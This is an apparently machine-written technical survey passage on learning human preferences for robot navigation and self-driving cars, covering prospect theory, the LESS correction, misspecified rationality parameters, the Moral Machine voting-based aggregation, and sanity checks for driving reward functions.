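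Tung and colleagues tested the rational-user assumption in July 2026 with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. The robot chooses among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action, 50 simulations generate possible outcomes, which are described by five features: the smallest gap to a pedestrian, how far the robot makes pedestrians deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness and the number of collisions. Simulated users compared actions using expected utility, prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, or a stronger version of prospect theory in which a 1% chance counts as nearly 12%. One learner fitted their choices by assuming expected utility, while the other estimated the feature weights and the prospect-theory parameters together.

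As one would expect, each learner did better when its assumptions matched the user. With users who followed prospect theory, the learner that allowed for it chose much better actions in new scenes, and its regret fell steadily as it received more answers, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. With users who followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better because the other learner's additional parameters only slowed learning. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave tests with people to future work.

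They also measured regret by the user's own valuation, including the user's exaggeration of risk, which a designer may not want a robot to copy. Once the software has separated the weights from the user's attitude to risk, the robot could use the weights with the true probabilities.

Evidence from people is harder to interpret. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people to imagine shopping for a delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each of nine trials, participants chose among routes through a shop that took 5, 10 or 20 minutes, where the quicker routes carried more risk of being coughed on by sick people. The researchers reported that prospect theory matched these choices better than expected risk or conditional value at risk, which looks only at the worst outcomes.

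Each model was scored by the closest match among the kinds of behaviour it could produce. Expected risk could produce one kind, conditional value at risk two, and prospect theory three, including those of the other two models, so prospect theory could not have scored worse than either. The more informative findings are that most people did not choose according to expected risk, and that their answers to questionnaires about risk-taking and time pressure did not correlate with their routes. Similarly, the students often failed to recognise their own driving style.

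Prospect theory also has alternatives in driving research. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes risk allostasis theory, in which drivers adjust their driving to keep the risk they feel near a target level rather than maximise a utility. If so, a fixed trade-off between speed and safety would describe them poorly, because they would drive faster on a safer road.

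### Why near-copies of a route change the prediction

Suppose a person can go around an obstacle on the left or on the right and likes both routes equally. The noisy-rational model gives each a probability of ½. Now add a second route on the right that is almost identical to the first. All three have the same utility $U$, so the probability of going left becomes

$$\frac{e^U}{e^U + e^U + e^U} = \frac13,$$

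and the probability of going right rises to ⅔, although the person has no new reason to go right. With three near-copies on the right, the probability of going left falls to ¼.

The extra copy can reverse a prediction. In the worked example, the hurried passenger picks the quick trajectory A over B with probability 0.60. If she also sees a copy of B with a trivial difference, the formula gives A only 0.43 and the two versions of B a total of 0.57. The copy also affects learning. If the passenger picks either version of B, the probability of the cautious weights rises from 0.50 to 0.57, compared with 0.61 when there is only one B.

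Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem. A commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus should not drive less often because the company paints some of its buses blue. Stanford's course book attributes the problem to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another never depend on what else is available.

A comparison query with two options avoids the problem because it has no third option, but demonstrations do not avoid it, because the noisy-rational model treats a demonstration as a choice from every trajectory the person could have produced. Those trajectories are unevenly spread. There may be thousands of similar ways to pass an obstacle in open space and few to squeeze between two obstacles.

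Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each trajectory's score by the number of similar trajectories:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{U(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')},\qquad s(\xi,\xi') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(\xi)-\phi(\xi')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The similarity $s$ is 1 for two trajectories with the same features and falls towards 0 as their features become more different. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly $s$ falls, and the software estimates $\sigma$ from a sample of trajectories. If the two routes on the right are exact copies, each has a sum of 2 in the denominator, so together they count as one route and the probability of going left returns to ½. If their similarity is 0.5, each has a sum of 1.5, and the probability of going left is 0.43.

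### Tests of the correction

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a route on the left and an equally long one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. A second group of 37 had the same two routes plus two more on the right, similar to the first one there. From the first group's answers, the noisy-rational model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and the corrected model, LESS, predicts 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, or about 15 people.

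This share differs significantly from the noisy-rational prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). However, the group was small, and the researchers' equivalence test couldn't rule out a true share about 16 percentage points away from the LESS prediction. People may treat near-copies partly as separate options. They also favoured one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted.

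In simulations, each model learned better from demonstrations that followed its own formula. The simulations also showed that the noisy-rational learner infers too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible trajectories, because their scores enlarge the denominator of its formula, and too much from an unusual demonstration.

The problem is worse on a real arm, where software cannot list every possible trajectory and has to use a sample. In separate tasks, twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee mug, keeping the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. The researchers then drew ten different samples of trajectories and checked whether the same demonstration led to the same conclusions with each one. In the laptop task, LESS was significantly more consistent than the other model with samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories,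 but there was no difference with 300 or 1,000. The results were similar in the table task. In the body task, the two models differed significantly only with samples of 1,000.

When the software learned from all 12 people's demonstrations at once, the noisy-rational model gave more consistent results when samples were small. Bobu and colleagues think this is because a few unusual demonstrations dominated its conclusions every time. Consistent conclusions can still be wrong, and the researchers could not check these because they did not know the true weights for the real demonstrations.

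### What a wrong rationality parameter does to the weights

In the grid-world experiments, guessing the rationality parameter $\beta$ too high did more harm than guessing it too low. With a linear utility, the harm depends on whether the learner can change the length of the weight vector. If it can, a learner that assumes a $\beta$ five times too high will, after enough varied answers, learn weights one fifth as long, which still point in the right direction and so rank every trajectory correctly. If the length is fixed, or if the learner chooses from a fixed list of weight vectors, it can't compensate in this way.

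Suppose the passenger from the worked example is cautious but careless, with a true $\beta$ of 0.2, and answers 100 questions like the one about A and B. She picks B 53 times. If the learner assumes $\beta = 0.2$, the odds are about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the cautious weights. If it assumes $\beta = 5$, the odds are about 800 to 1 in favour of the hurried weights, and more answers in the same proportion would make it more confident in them. The cautious weights imply a larger difference in utility between the two cars than the hurried weights, so at a high $\beta$ they predict her answers more confidently, and their likelihood falls more with each answer that contradicts them.

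Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether a fitted $\beta$ helps when people's mistakes are not random. Their simulated demonstrators were short-sighted, paid too much attention to the most intense moment, or were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting $\beta$ helped with the first two biases but not with optimism, and a learner with a fitted $\beta$ often did much worse than one that used the correct model of the bias. With optimism, the best $\beta$ for one utility was often a poor choice for another. With strong short-sightedness, the noisy-rational formula fitted the behaviour well, but nearly all candidate utilities fitted it equally well, so a good fit does not guarantee that the learned utility is correct.

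The parameter also determines which kind of feedback the robot should ask for. A demonstration is the most informative kind when people are very reliable, but a comparison is better when they are unreliable, even if they are equally unreliable at both. A noisy demonstrator can produce any of many uninformative trajectories, whereas a comparison limits the choice to two. This is a reason to doubt the rule of always starting with a demonstration, which Palan and colleagues followed with the robot arm.

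Seven people also took part in a study with real feedback. For each of five known utilities, they answered five comparisons and gave five demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls. The researchers estimated each person's $\beta$ from four of the utilities and used it to infer the fifth. The estimated $\beta$ improved inference from demonstrations, and helped most when the software could choose between the two kinds of feedback. It made little difference with comparisons alone, because people answered almost perfectly.

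Ghosal and colleagues note that the software could also estimate $\beta$ without a known utility, by averaging over possible utilities. This works only if the scale of the weights is fixed.

### How small errors can become large

Even a fitted $\beta$ only approximates how people choose. Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew the type of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that always assumed the noisy-rational model with $\beta = 10$. In random environments and in a driving environment, the wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the irrationality itself did. Given Ghosal and colleagues' findings, the high $\beta$ may account for part of this harm.

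Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the model of the person has to be. They proved that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose utility the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the weights is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two possible settings of the weights.

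In one example, a person's preferences depend on one unknown number between 0 and 1, and people with a higher number prefer higher actions. The person follows the noisy-rational model, except that if their number is almost 0, they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval close to 1. If the learner doesn't know about this exception and sees one action in that interval, it infers that the number is high, whereas a learner that knew about the exception would infer that the number is almost 0. The interval can be so narrow that the exception hardly changes the person's behaviour overall.

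Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the action that the robot happens to observe. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked for conditions that rule such cases out, and proved that under them

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right].$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the true weights, $\tilde\theta$ the learned ones, $\pi^*$ the person's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model of it. The right-hand side averages the divergence between the two over the situations the person visits. With $c = 1$ and an average divergence of 0.01, the typical error in the weights is at most about 0.14. Because the error is squared on the left-hand side, the divergence has to shrink a hundredfold to guarantee an error ten times smaller.

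The result requires two conditions:

- The demonstrations must determine the true weights uniquely.
- Both the person's behaviour and the assumed model must be strongly log-concave in the weights, so that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward by at least an amount $c$ in every direction.

Roughly, the second condition means an action that becomes less attractive as a weight rises can't become attractive again if the weight keeps rising. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a disastrously wrong utility without knowing it. Nobody can check the condition directly, because it concerns how real people would behave under every possible set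 of weights.

The theorem covers demonstrations, but comparisons have a similar requirement. With a linear utility, the curvature is the total information from all the questions. If no question tests a weight, such as the one for lane keeping in the worked example, the curvature for that weight is zero and its estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. The curvature is also close to zero when every answer is nearly certain.

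For particular biases, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself. If a person misunderstands how the world responds to their actions, the bound grows in proportion to the size of the misunderstanding. But with five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the multiplier is 4,000, so the guarantee is useful only for tiny errors.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. In three grid worlds and a simulated lunar lander, simulated demonstrators overestimated their control, were short-sighted, underestimated the engine power they needed or were still learning the task. In every case, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred utility. Ten people also flew the lander. They tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred utility fell as the assumed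 model came closer to their behaviour.

Each of these tasks had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad or the reward for reaching a goal. The experiments therefore don't show whether small errors in the model can change the trade-off between several features, which a driving utility has to get right.

### When the simple model is good enough

A planner needs the learned utility to rank trajectories correctly, and the noisy-rational model can often achieve that even when its choice probabilities are wrong. If the outcomes are certain, prospect theory's function $v$ always rises with utility, so both models rank the options in the same order, though they may differ on how often people make mistakes. Outcomes were certain in most of the comparisons that people answered about highway cars and robot arms, because each video showed one finished movement.

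When outcomes are uncertain, the two models predict different choices only over a limited range. For a choice between a certain \$100 and an 80% chance of a prize, both predict that people will take the \$100 if the prize is below \$125 and the gamble if it is above \$176, using Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values. In the yellow-light study, when one option was far better on average, people chose it 93% of the time.

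The simple model has fewer parameters to estimate, which matters when a passenger answers only a few dozen questions. Tung and colleagues' results show the harm unnecessary parameters can do, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their own model could overfit with too little data. Comparisons between two options also avoid the similar-options problem, and the people in Ghosal and colleagues' study answered them almost perfectly. Wilde and colleagues found that quite different weights can produce the same driving, so errors in the learned weights do not always change how the car drives.

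A planner, however, has to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes even if the questions never showed any. Weights that rank finished trajectories correctly do not determine whether a passenger would accept a 1% risk of a collision to save two minutes. If the car multiplies her weight on collisions by the true probability, it may take risks that she would refuse, because she treats 1% as 4% or more. To learn how she treats risk, the software would have to ask her about risky choices directly, and the only 2026 experiment that did so used simulated users.

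## The Moral Machine data: a linear utility for whom a car should spare

How much risk a passenger accepts is partly up to her, but a car that cannot stop in time may also have to choose which other people it hits. The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, asked the public to make that choice. Computer scientists then fitted a linear utility to each visitor's answers and averaged 1.3 million of these utilities into one rule for the car. The mathematics is nearly the same as for comparison queries about overtaking, but the car would apply the resulting utility to everyone on the road.

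### Thirteen dilemmas per visit

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports results from a website that shows each visitor two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one the car stays on course, in the other it swerves, and each outcome kills a different group of one to five characters. The 20 types of character include a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. The visitor clicks on the outcome they find preferable.

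The Moral Machine site presents dilemmas in sessions of 13. One is entirely random, and the other 12 include two for each of six contrasts: sex, age, fitness, social status, humans against pets, and more lives against fewer. The site also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. By 2018 it had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

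The researchers measured how much each attribute changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over all the other attributes. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Respondents also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and saving more lives, but only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents formed three clusters. A mostly East Asian and Islamic cluster had a much weaker preference for the young, and a largely Latin American one had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

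### From clicks to a decision in four steps

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people, whom it calls voters.

1. They describe each outcome by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 character types, and how many there are in total.
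2. They fit a linear utility for each voter. Voter $i$ has weights $w_i$ and picks outcome $x$ over outcome $z$ with probability $\Phi\big(w_i^\top(x-z)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the probit version of the noisy-rational model.
3. They average the weights of all $N$ voters, $\bar w = \frac1N\sum_i w_i$.
4. In a new dilemma, the car chooses the outcome with the highest $\bar w^\top x$.

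Noothigattu and colleagues intend the last step only for cases where there is no technical solution and the law does not settle what the car should do.

Linearity simplifies all of this. Each voter's likelihood has a single peak, so software can fit more than a million models. Averaging the voters' weights also gives every outcome exactly the mean of their individual scores, which averaging the parameters of neural networks would not generally do. In an emergency, the car has to compute only one weighted sum for each option.

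The second step has less data, with about 14 answers per voter to fit 23 weights. If the 14 feature differences are linearly independent, some set of weights agrees with every answer, and scaling those weights up always raises the likelihood. The likelihood then has no maximum, so the fit needs a prior or early stopping to give finite weights. The total number of characters is the sum of the 20 character counts, so including it adds nothing to a linear utility.

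Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few. In their simulations with ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the models learned for 20 voters led to the right collective choice among five options 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, this fell to 74.6%. They point to a related project on distributing donated food, in which many voters answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

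### What the guarantee and the 98% establish

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in this model, the outcome with the highest average utility wins, at least in a tie, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. This covers rules that can otherwise disagree, such as plurality, which counts first places, and the Borda count, which gives points for every place in a ranking. Suppose outcome $a$ has a higher average utility than outcome $b$. Because the normally distributed errors all have the same variance, any ranking with $a$ above $b$ is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. Such a rule therefore cannot elect $b$ and reject $a$.

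The theorem concerns the rankings that the averaged model generates, which may differ from the voters' own. Suppose the car can kill either two adults or one child, and three voters have the following weights.

| Voter | Weight per adult killed | Weight per child killed | Utility of killing two adults | Utility of killing one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
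| Third | −1 | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Average | −1 | −2.33 | −2 | −2.33 |

Two of the three would rather the car killed one child than two adults, and that outcome gets 56% of the votes in their combined models. It gets only 37% in the averaged model, so the car kills the two adults. All the voting rules covered by the theorem lead to that decision, because they start from the averaged model.

The third voter's preference wins because her weights are large. The size of weights fitted to comparisons reflects both the strength of a preference and the consistency of the answers. If she held the same views but answered more carelessly, and her fitted weights were half as large, the average would favour sparing the two adults. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people who answer consistently.

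To check how often averaging changes the outcome in practice, Noothigattu and colleagues drew 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the averaged model's choice in each with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This is good evidence that conflicts like the one in the table are rare in these data. The test does not show whether the voters' models are accurate, because it compares the averaged model only with those models and not with people's actual choices.

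### Borrowing strength from other people

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, addressed the shortage of answers per person. They also gave each respondent a linear utility, but on 18 more abstract features, such as being female, old or a doctor, which several character types share. They then assumed that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, follow a normal distribution:

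$$w_i \sim \mathcal N(w^g, \Sigma^g).$$

Here $w^g$ is the group's average, and $\Sigma^g$ describes how much members differ and which weights tend to go together. A respondent who has answered few dilemmas gets an estimate close to the group's average, while the estimate for someone who has answered many can be further from it. If people who value infants also tend to value pregnant women, a respondent's answers about infants help estimate their weight on pregnant women.

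The model learned from each person's first eight choices and was tested on the remaining five. Its accuracy improved as the sample grew from 4 to 128 people. A model that treated each person separately did not improve, because it could not use one respondent's data to predict another's choices. People also answered faster when the model was more certain of their choice, which suggests that they found it harder to decide when the model gave the two options similar utilities.

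Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model keeps the differences between people that Noothigattu and colleagues average out, but it does not combine people's preferences into the single decision a car needs. Kim and colleagues name the voting-based method as a natural complement. Noothigattu and colleagues cite the hierarchical model as a remedy for having only 14 answers per voter. They also suggest summarising the population by several typical models instead of one, although their theorem would no longer apply.

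### How far a weighted sum fits the answers

Neither study tested whether people's choices are close to linear. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) did, using about 15.2 million dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians and fitting one utility function to everybody.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One weight for each character type | 71.9% |
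| The same, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 75.6% |
| Neural network with over 3,000 parameters | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority's answer to that dilemma | 80.4% |

The second model has only 22 weights and comes within 1.2 points of the neural network. The last row shows the best score possible for any model that makes the same prediction for everyone. About a fifth of the answers therefore went against the majority on the same dilemma, and no single utility can represent both these answers and the majority's.

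The weighted sum made systematic errors. When a person was crossing illegally and the car had to swerve to avoid them, the penalties for illegal crossing and for swerving could add up to more than the difference in value between a human and an animal. In one such dilemma the model predicted that 70% of people would let the human die, but 30% did. Agrawal and colleagues added a feature for choices between humans and animals, and later others for combinations of features, until the weighted sum matched the neural network.

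The linear utility also fails when the same adult is added to both groups. This changes both utilities by the same amount, so under the model it can't affect the choice. Yet when a group with children was crossing illegally, people were less inclined to spare it if an adult was added to both sides, perhaps because they excused children for breaking the rule but not adults. In a new experiment, three of the four differences that the researchers had predicted from this were significant, and seven of the eight cases where they expected no difference showed none.

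### A choice with no way to say "treat them equally"

All these models learn from choices about which of two groups to spare. A visitor who wants the car to ignore age still has to choose one of the groups. If she spares the child over the old man 70% of the time, her fitted utility for sparing the child is 0.52 higher. A car that always chooses the option with the higher utility would spare the child every time.

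Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much the question format affects people's answers. They asked people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, one attribute at a time. When respondents had to choose between women and men, 87.7% chose to save women. In another group, which could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people when it was offered. With that option available, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives.

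A request for equal treatment differs from the "about equal" answer in the robot studies, which meant that a person saw little difference between two movements. Someone who asks for equal treatment may care a great deal about who dies and still not want the car to consider age or sex. In a linear utility, the request would mean zero weights on those features.

The Moral Machine team objected to Bigman and Gray's wording, in which the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They said the third could equally well be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this with a second study, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In that study, 92.6% still chose the third option for sex and 84.7% for social status. The Moral Machine team replied that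 the change of wording had nevertheless reduced the equality answers by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after a session. There was one slider for each of nine preferences, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the settings still favoured humans, more lives, the young and those crossing legally. The most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was equal treatment, although the same people's choices had favoured high-status characters. The sliders started at an estimate based on each visitor's own answers, which may have kept some settings close to those answers.

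The two methods agree that most people want a car to save more lives and to ignore sex, fitness and status, but a utility fitted to forced choices also gives weight to those three features. The methods conflict on age, and its weight depends on how people are asked. In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission had already adopted a rule against any distinction based on personal features such as age.

### Minorities, missing people and certain deaths

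Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging to cancel out much of the noise in people's answers. It should cancel out random errors, but not a bias that most people share, such as the one towards high-status characters.

Averaging causes a different problem when voters really disagree. Suppose a quarter of voters have one weight vector and the rest have another of equal length, and that feature differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction. If the two vectors are at right angles, the averaged utility gives the minority's choice in about 20% of the dilemmas on which the groups disagree. If they are 150 degrees apart, it does so in about 9%. The minority therefore gets its choice in less than a proportional share of these dilemmas, and that share shrinks as the disagreement grows.

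An average over visitors also depends on who visits. The countries in the cluster analysis had between 101 and 448,125 respondents, so the largest would count more than 4,000 times as much as the smallest. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were self-selected and may not represent their countries, and say that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word. They argue that the data are still informative because the results match known cultural differences between countries. Bigman and Gray provide some independent support. When they gave more representative samples from two countries only two options, the results closely matched the website's. In those countries, at least, the format of the question seems to matter more than who answered it.

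The website also showed every death as certain and every character as correctly identified, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. As the experiments on risk showed, weights fitted to choices between certain outcomes may not predict choices between uncertain ones. A 10% risk to each of three people and a 30% risk to one person both come to 0.3 expected deaths, so a utility that counts deaths rates them equally, but the data don't show whether people would. Noothigattu and colleagues list the missing probabilities and degrees of harm among their limitations, and ask whether features such as sex and profession should play any part in deciding who lives.

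Some critics object to how the data is used rather than to its quality. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad had described the experiment as purely descriptive, and that some of the same researchers then proposed using the answers to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues are open about this change of purpose. They argue that ethicists do not agree on principles either, and that society's averaged choice can serve as a fallback while people add legal and ethical rules over time.

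### Would the same people answer the same way again?

The Moral Machine has about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor almost never sees the same one twice, and the data can hardly show whether a person's answers are stable. The best recent evidence on stability comes from asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. The format is the same, and the researchers also fit linear utilities.

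Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session with the order of patients and features shuffled. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, found rates of 10% to 18% for controversial pairs, and about 1% or less for uncontroversial pairs in one of their two studies. They also cite a 2023 study of trolley-type dilemmas by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their judgement.

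If people changed their answers about cars as often as they did about kidneys, one to three of a visitor's 13 answers would be different on another day. The number would depend on how many of the choices were close, and the noisy-rational model predicts changes on close choices.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session, and two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This is harder to reconcile with fixed weights, because random slips would reduce the agreement by the same amount whatever the gap. Over time, some people began to consider fewer features, while others changed in no clear direction. For people whose answers and models were both unstable, prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher than for stable people, and grew over time. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a considered change of mind but not an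 answer given out of fatigue, and that it cannot distinguish the two from choices alone.

### How this differs from one passenger's driving style

A Moral Machine voter answers about 14 questions, compared with the dozens a passenger answers to teach a car her driving style. The car then uses an average across voters, which may contradict an individual voter's answers, instead of one passenger's own weights. Driving-style software also keeps a distribution over possible weights and can ask about whatever is still uncertain. The voting-based system keeps only a single estimate for each voter, and the website did not choose its dilemmas to resolve what a visitor's earlier answers had left uncertain.

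The consequences also fall on different people. If the learned style is too aggressive, the passenger notices on the next drive and can correct it. The pedestrians in a dilemma may never have visited the website, and the car will face such choices so rarely that it will get hardly any feedback. A passenger is also the authority on her own comfort, so a utility that predicts her choices is close to what the car needs, whereas an accurate prediction of what most people would click does not settle whom a car should spare.

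## Setting the weights of road-vehicle planners

Emergencies with only bad outcomes are rare, but a car's planner repeatedly chooses a trajectory on every ordinary drive. The hand-tuned weights in its cost function largely determine the driving style. Attempts to learn these weights have relied more on recorded driving and simulated passengers than on real passengers' answers.

### A cost inside hard limits

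In model predictive control, a common design, the software plans the next stretch of road, carries out only the first step of the plan, and then plans again from wherever the car is. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, use a planner of this kind. If the car needs $\Delta t$ seconds for a short piece of road, that piece costs

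$$\left(1 + w_1 a_{+}^2 + w_2 a_{-}^2 + w_3 a_y^2 + w_4 j_x^2 + w_5 j_y^2\right)\Delta t.$$

The 1 accounts for travel time. The features are the squares of acceleration ($a_+$), braking ($a_-$), sideways acceleration ($a_y$), and forward and sideways jerk ($j_x$ and $j_y$). Jerk is how quickly acceleration changes.

The planner minimises the total cost under hard constraints. The car must stay between the road edges and below a maximum speed, and its combined braking and cornering must stay within a cautious estimate of the tyres' grip. The planner rejects any trajectory that breaks a constraint. If leaving the road were just another term in the total cost, a large enough time saving could outweigh it.

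Driving round a bend at constant speed shows how the weight $w_3$ on sideways acceleration works. At speed $v$ on a bend of radius $r$, only travel time and sideways acceleration contribute to the cost, which is $1/v + w_3 v^3/r^2$ per metre. This is lowest when the sideways acceleration is $1/\sqrt{3w_3}$, whatever the radius. The table assumes a radius of 50 metres, and its last column adds a constraint of 4 m/s² on sideways acceleration.

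| Weight $w_3$ | Sideways acceleration with the lowest cost | Speed without the constraint | Speed with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 m/s² | 19 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 0.1 | 1.8 m/s² | 34 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 0.01 | 5.8 m/s² | 61 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 0.001 | 18.3 m/s² | 109 km/h | 51 km/h |

A tenfold change in the weight changes the cornering force only about threefold, so it makes sense to adjust such weights in powers of ten, as Theiner and colleagues do. The last two weights produce the same driving on this bend because the constraint sets the speed, so no passenger could tell them apart.

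On a real road all the weights act at once and the car never completes any of its plans, so engineers can't easily foresee the effect of a change and have to test each setting. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, says that judging one set of parameters takes thousands of driving scenarios or more. Tuning usually starts with simple scenarios, and each new one that goes badly may require further adjustment or extra parameters. Features that rise and fall together can also make the tuned planner unstable.

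Some newer planners use a single reward to choose both the manoeuvre and the exact path. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, describe tuning such a reward by hand as tedious. They learned the reward from human driving with inverse reinforcement learning, and report that it outperformed manual tuning by experts.

### Rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

Hand-set weights can contain errors that simple arithmetic reveals. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions. The rewards it reviewed came from research, mostly in simulators, rather than from production planners, but the checks apply equally to planner cost functions.

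Failing any of four checks means that the reward has a fault:

- It rewards a way of driving, such as staying in the lane centre, instead of the outcome, without any guarantee that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged.
- It ranks two trajectories in the opposite order from nearly everyone.
- It accepts more risk than people do.
- It has a loophole that a learner can exploit, for example by driving in circles to collect points for progress.

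The other four are warning signs: a missing outcome, an outcome counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

The second check is easy to work through for the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of added speed. It deducts 0.00002 points for collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, and up to 2 points each for being on the pavement or in the wrong lane. Suppose a car sets off on a 1 km trip, reaches 60 km/h, and crashes halfway after leaving its lane. Its score is

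$$500 + 0.05 \times 60 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501.$$

A car that stays parked scores 0, and one that completes the trip scores 1003. The reward ranks the completed trip above the crash, but it also ranks a guaranteed crash above staying parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate these scores for nine of the ten rewards they examined closely, and seven of those ranked the crash above staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, where safety matters less.

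The third check exposed the remaining two. One was for crossing a junction, with scores of about −10.1 for a crash, −1 for never moving and 0.8 for a successful crossing. If $p$ is the probability of success, driving and staying put are equally good when

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 0.835$, or about five successes for every crash. As the crossing is only about 20 metres long, this reward accepts a crash every 110 metres or so. The other reward accepts one about every kilometre. According to Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

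To require 100,000 km between crashes, the CARLA reward would have to penalize a crash by about 100 million points instead of 501. Researchers have a reason to avoid such large penalties, because a planner that crashes often early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

They also recommend the checks for learned rewards. The cautious passenger from the worked example, with weights (1, 2, 0.5) on progress, gap and lane keeping, gives trajectories A and B utilities of 1.65 and 2.15. A car parked in its lane far from traffic could score 0 for progress and 1 for each of the other two features, which gives a utility of 2.5. A planner with these weights would therefore keep the car parked rather than drive either trajectory. The passenger never said she wanted this, since both options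 in her question were moving cars.

Knox and colleagues doubt that a weighted sum is always the right form for a reward, because success may require both reaching the destination and not crashing. They also note that its terms often have units with no obvious exchange rate. All eight research teams that described their process had adjusted a linear reward by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. One alternative is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at \$11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost \$11.60. An engineer could then compare that risk with fuel or time, though a passenger might prefer a different exchange rate.

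### Ranking a human driver above random alternatives

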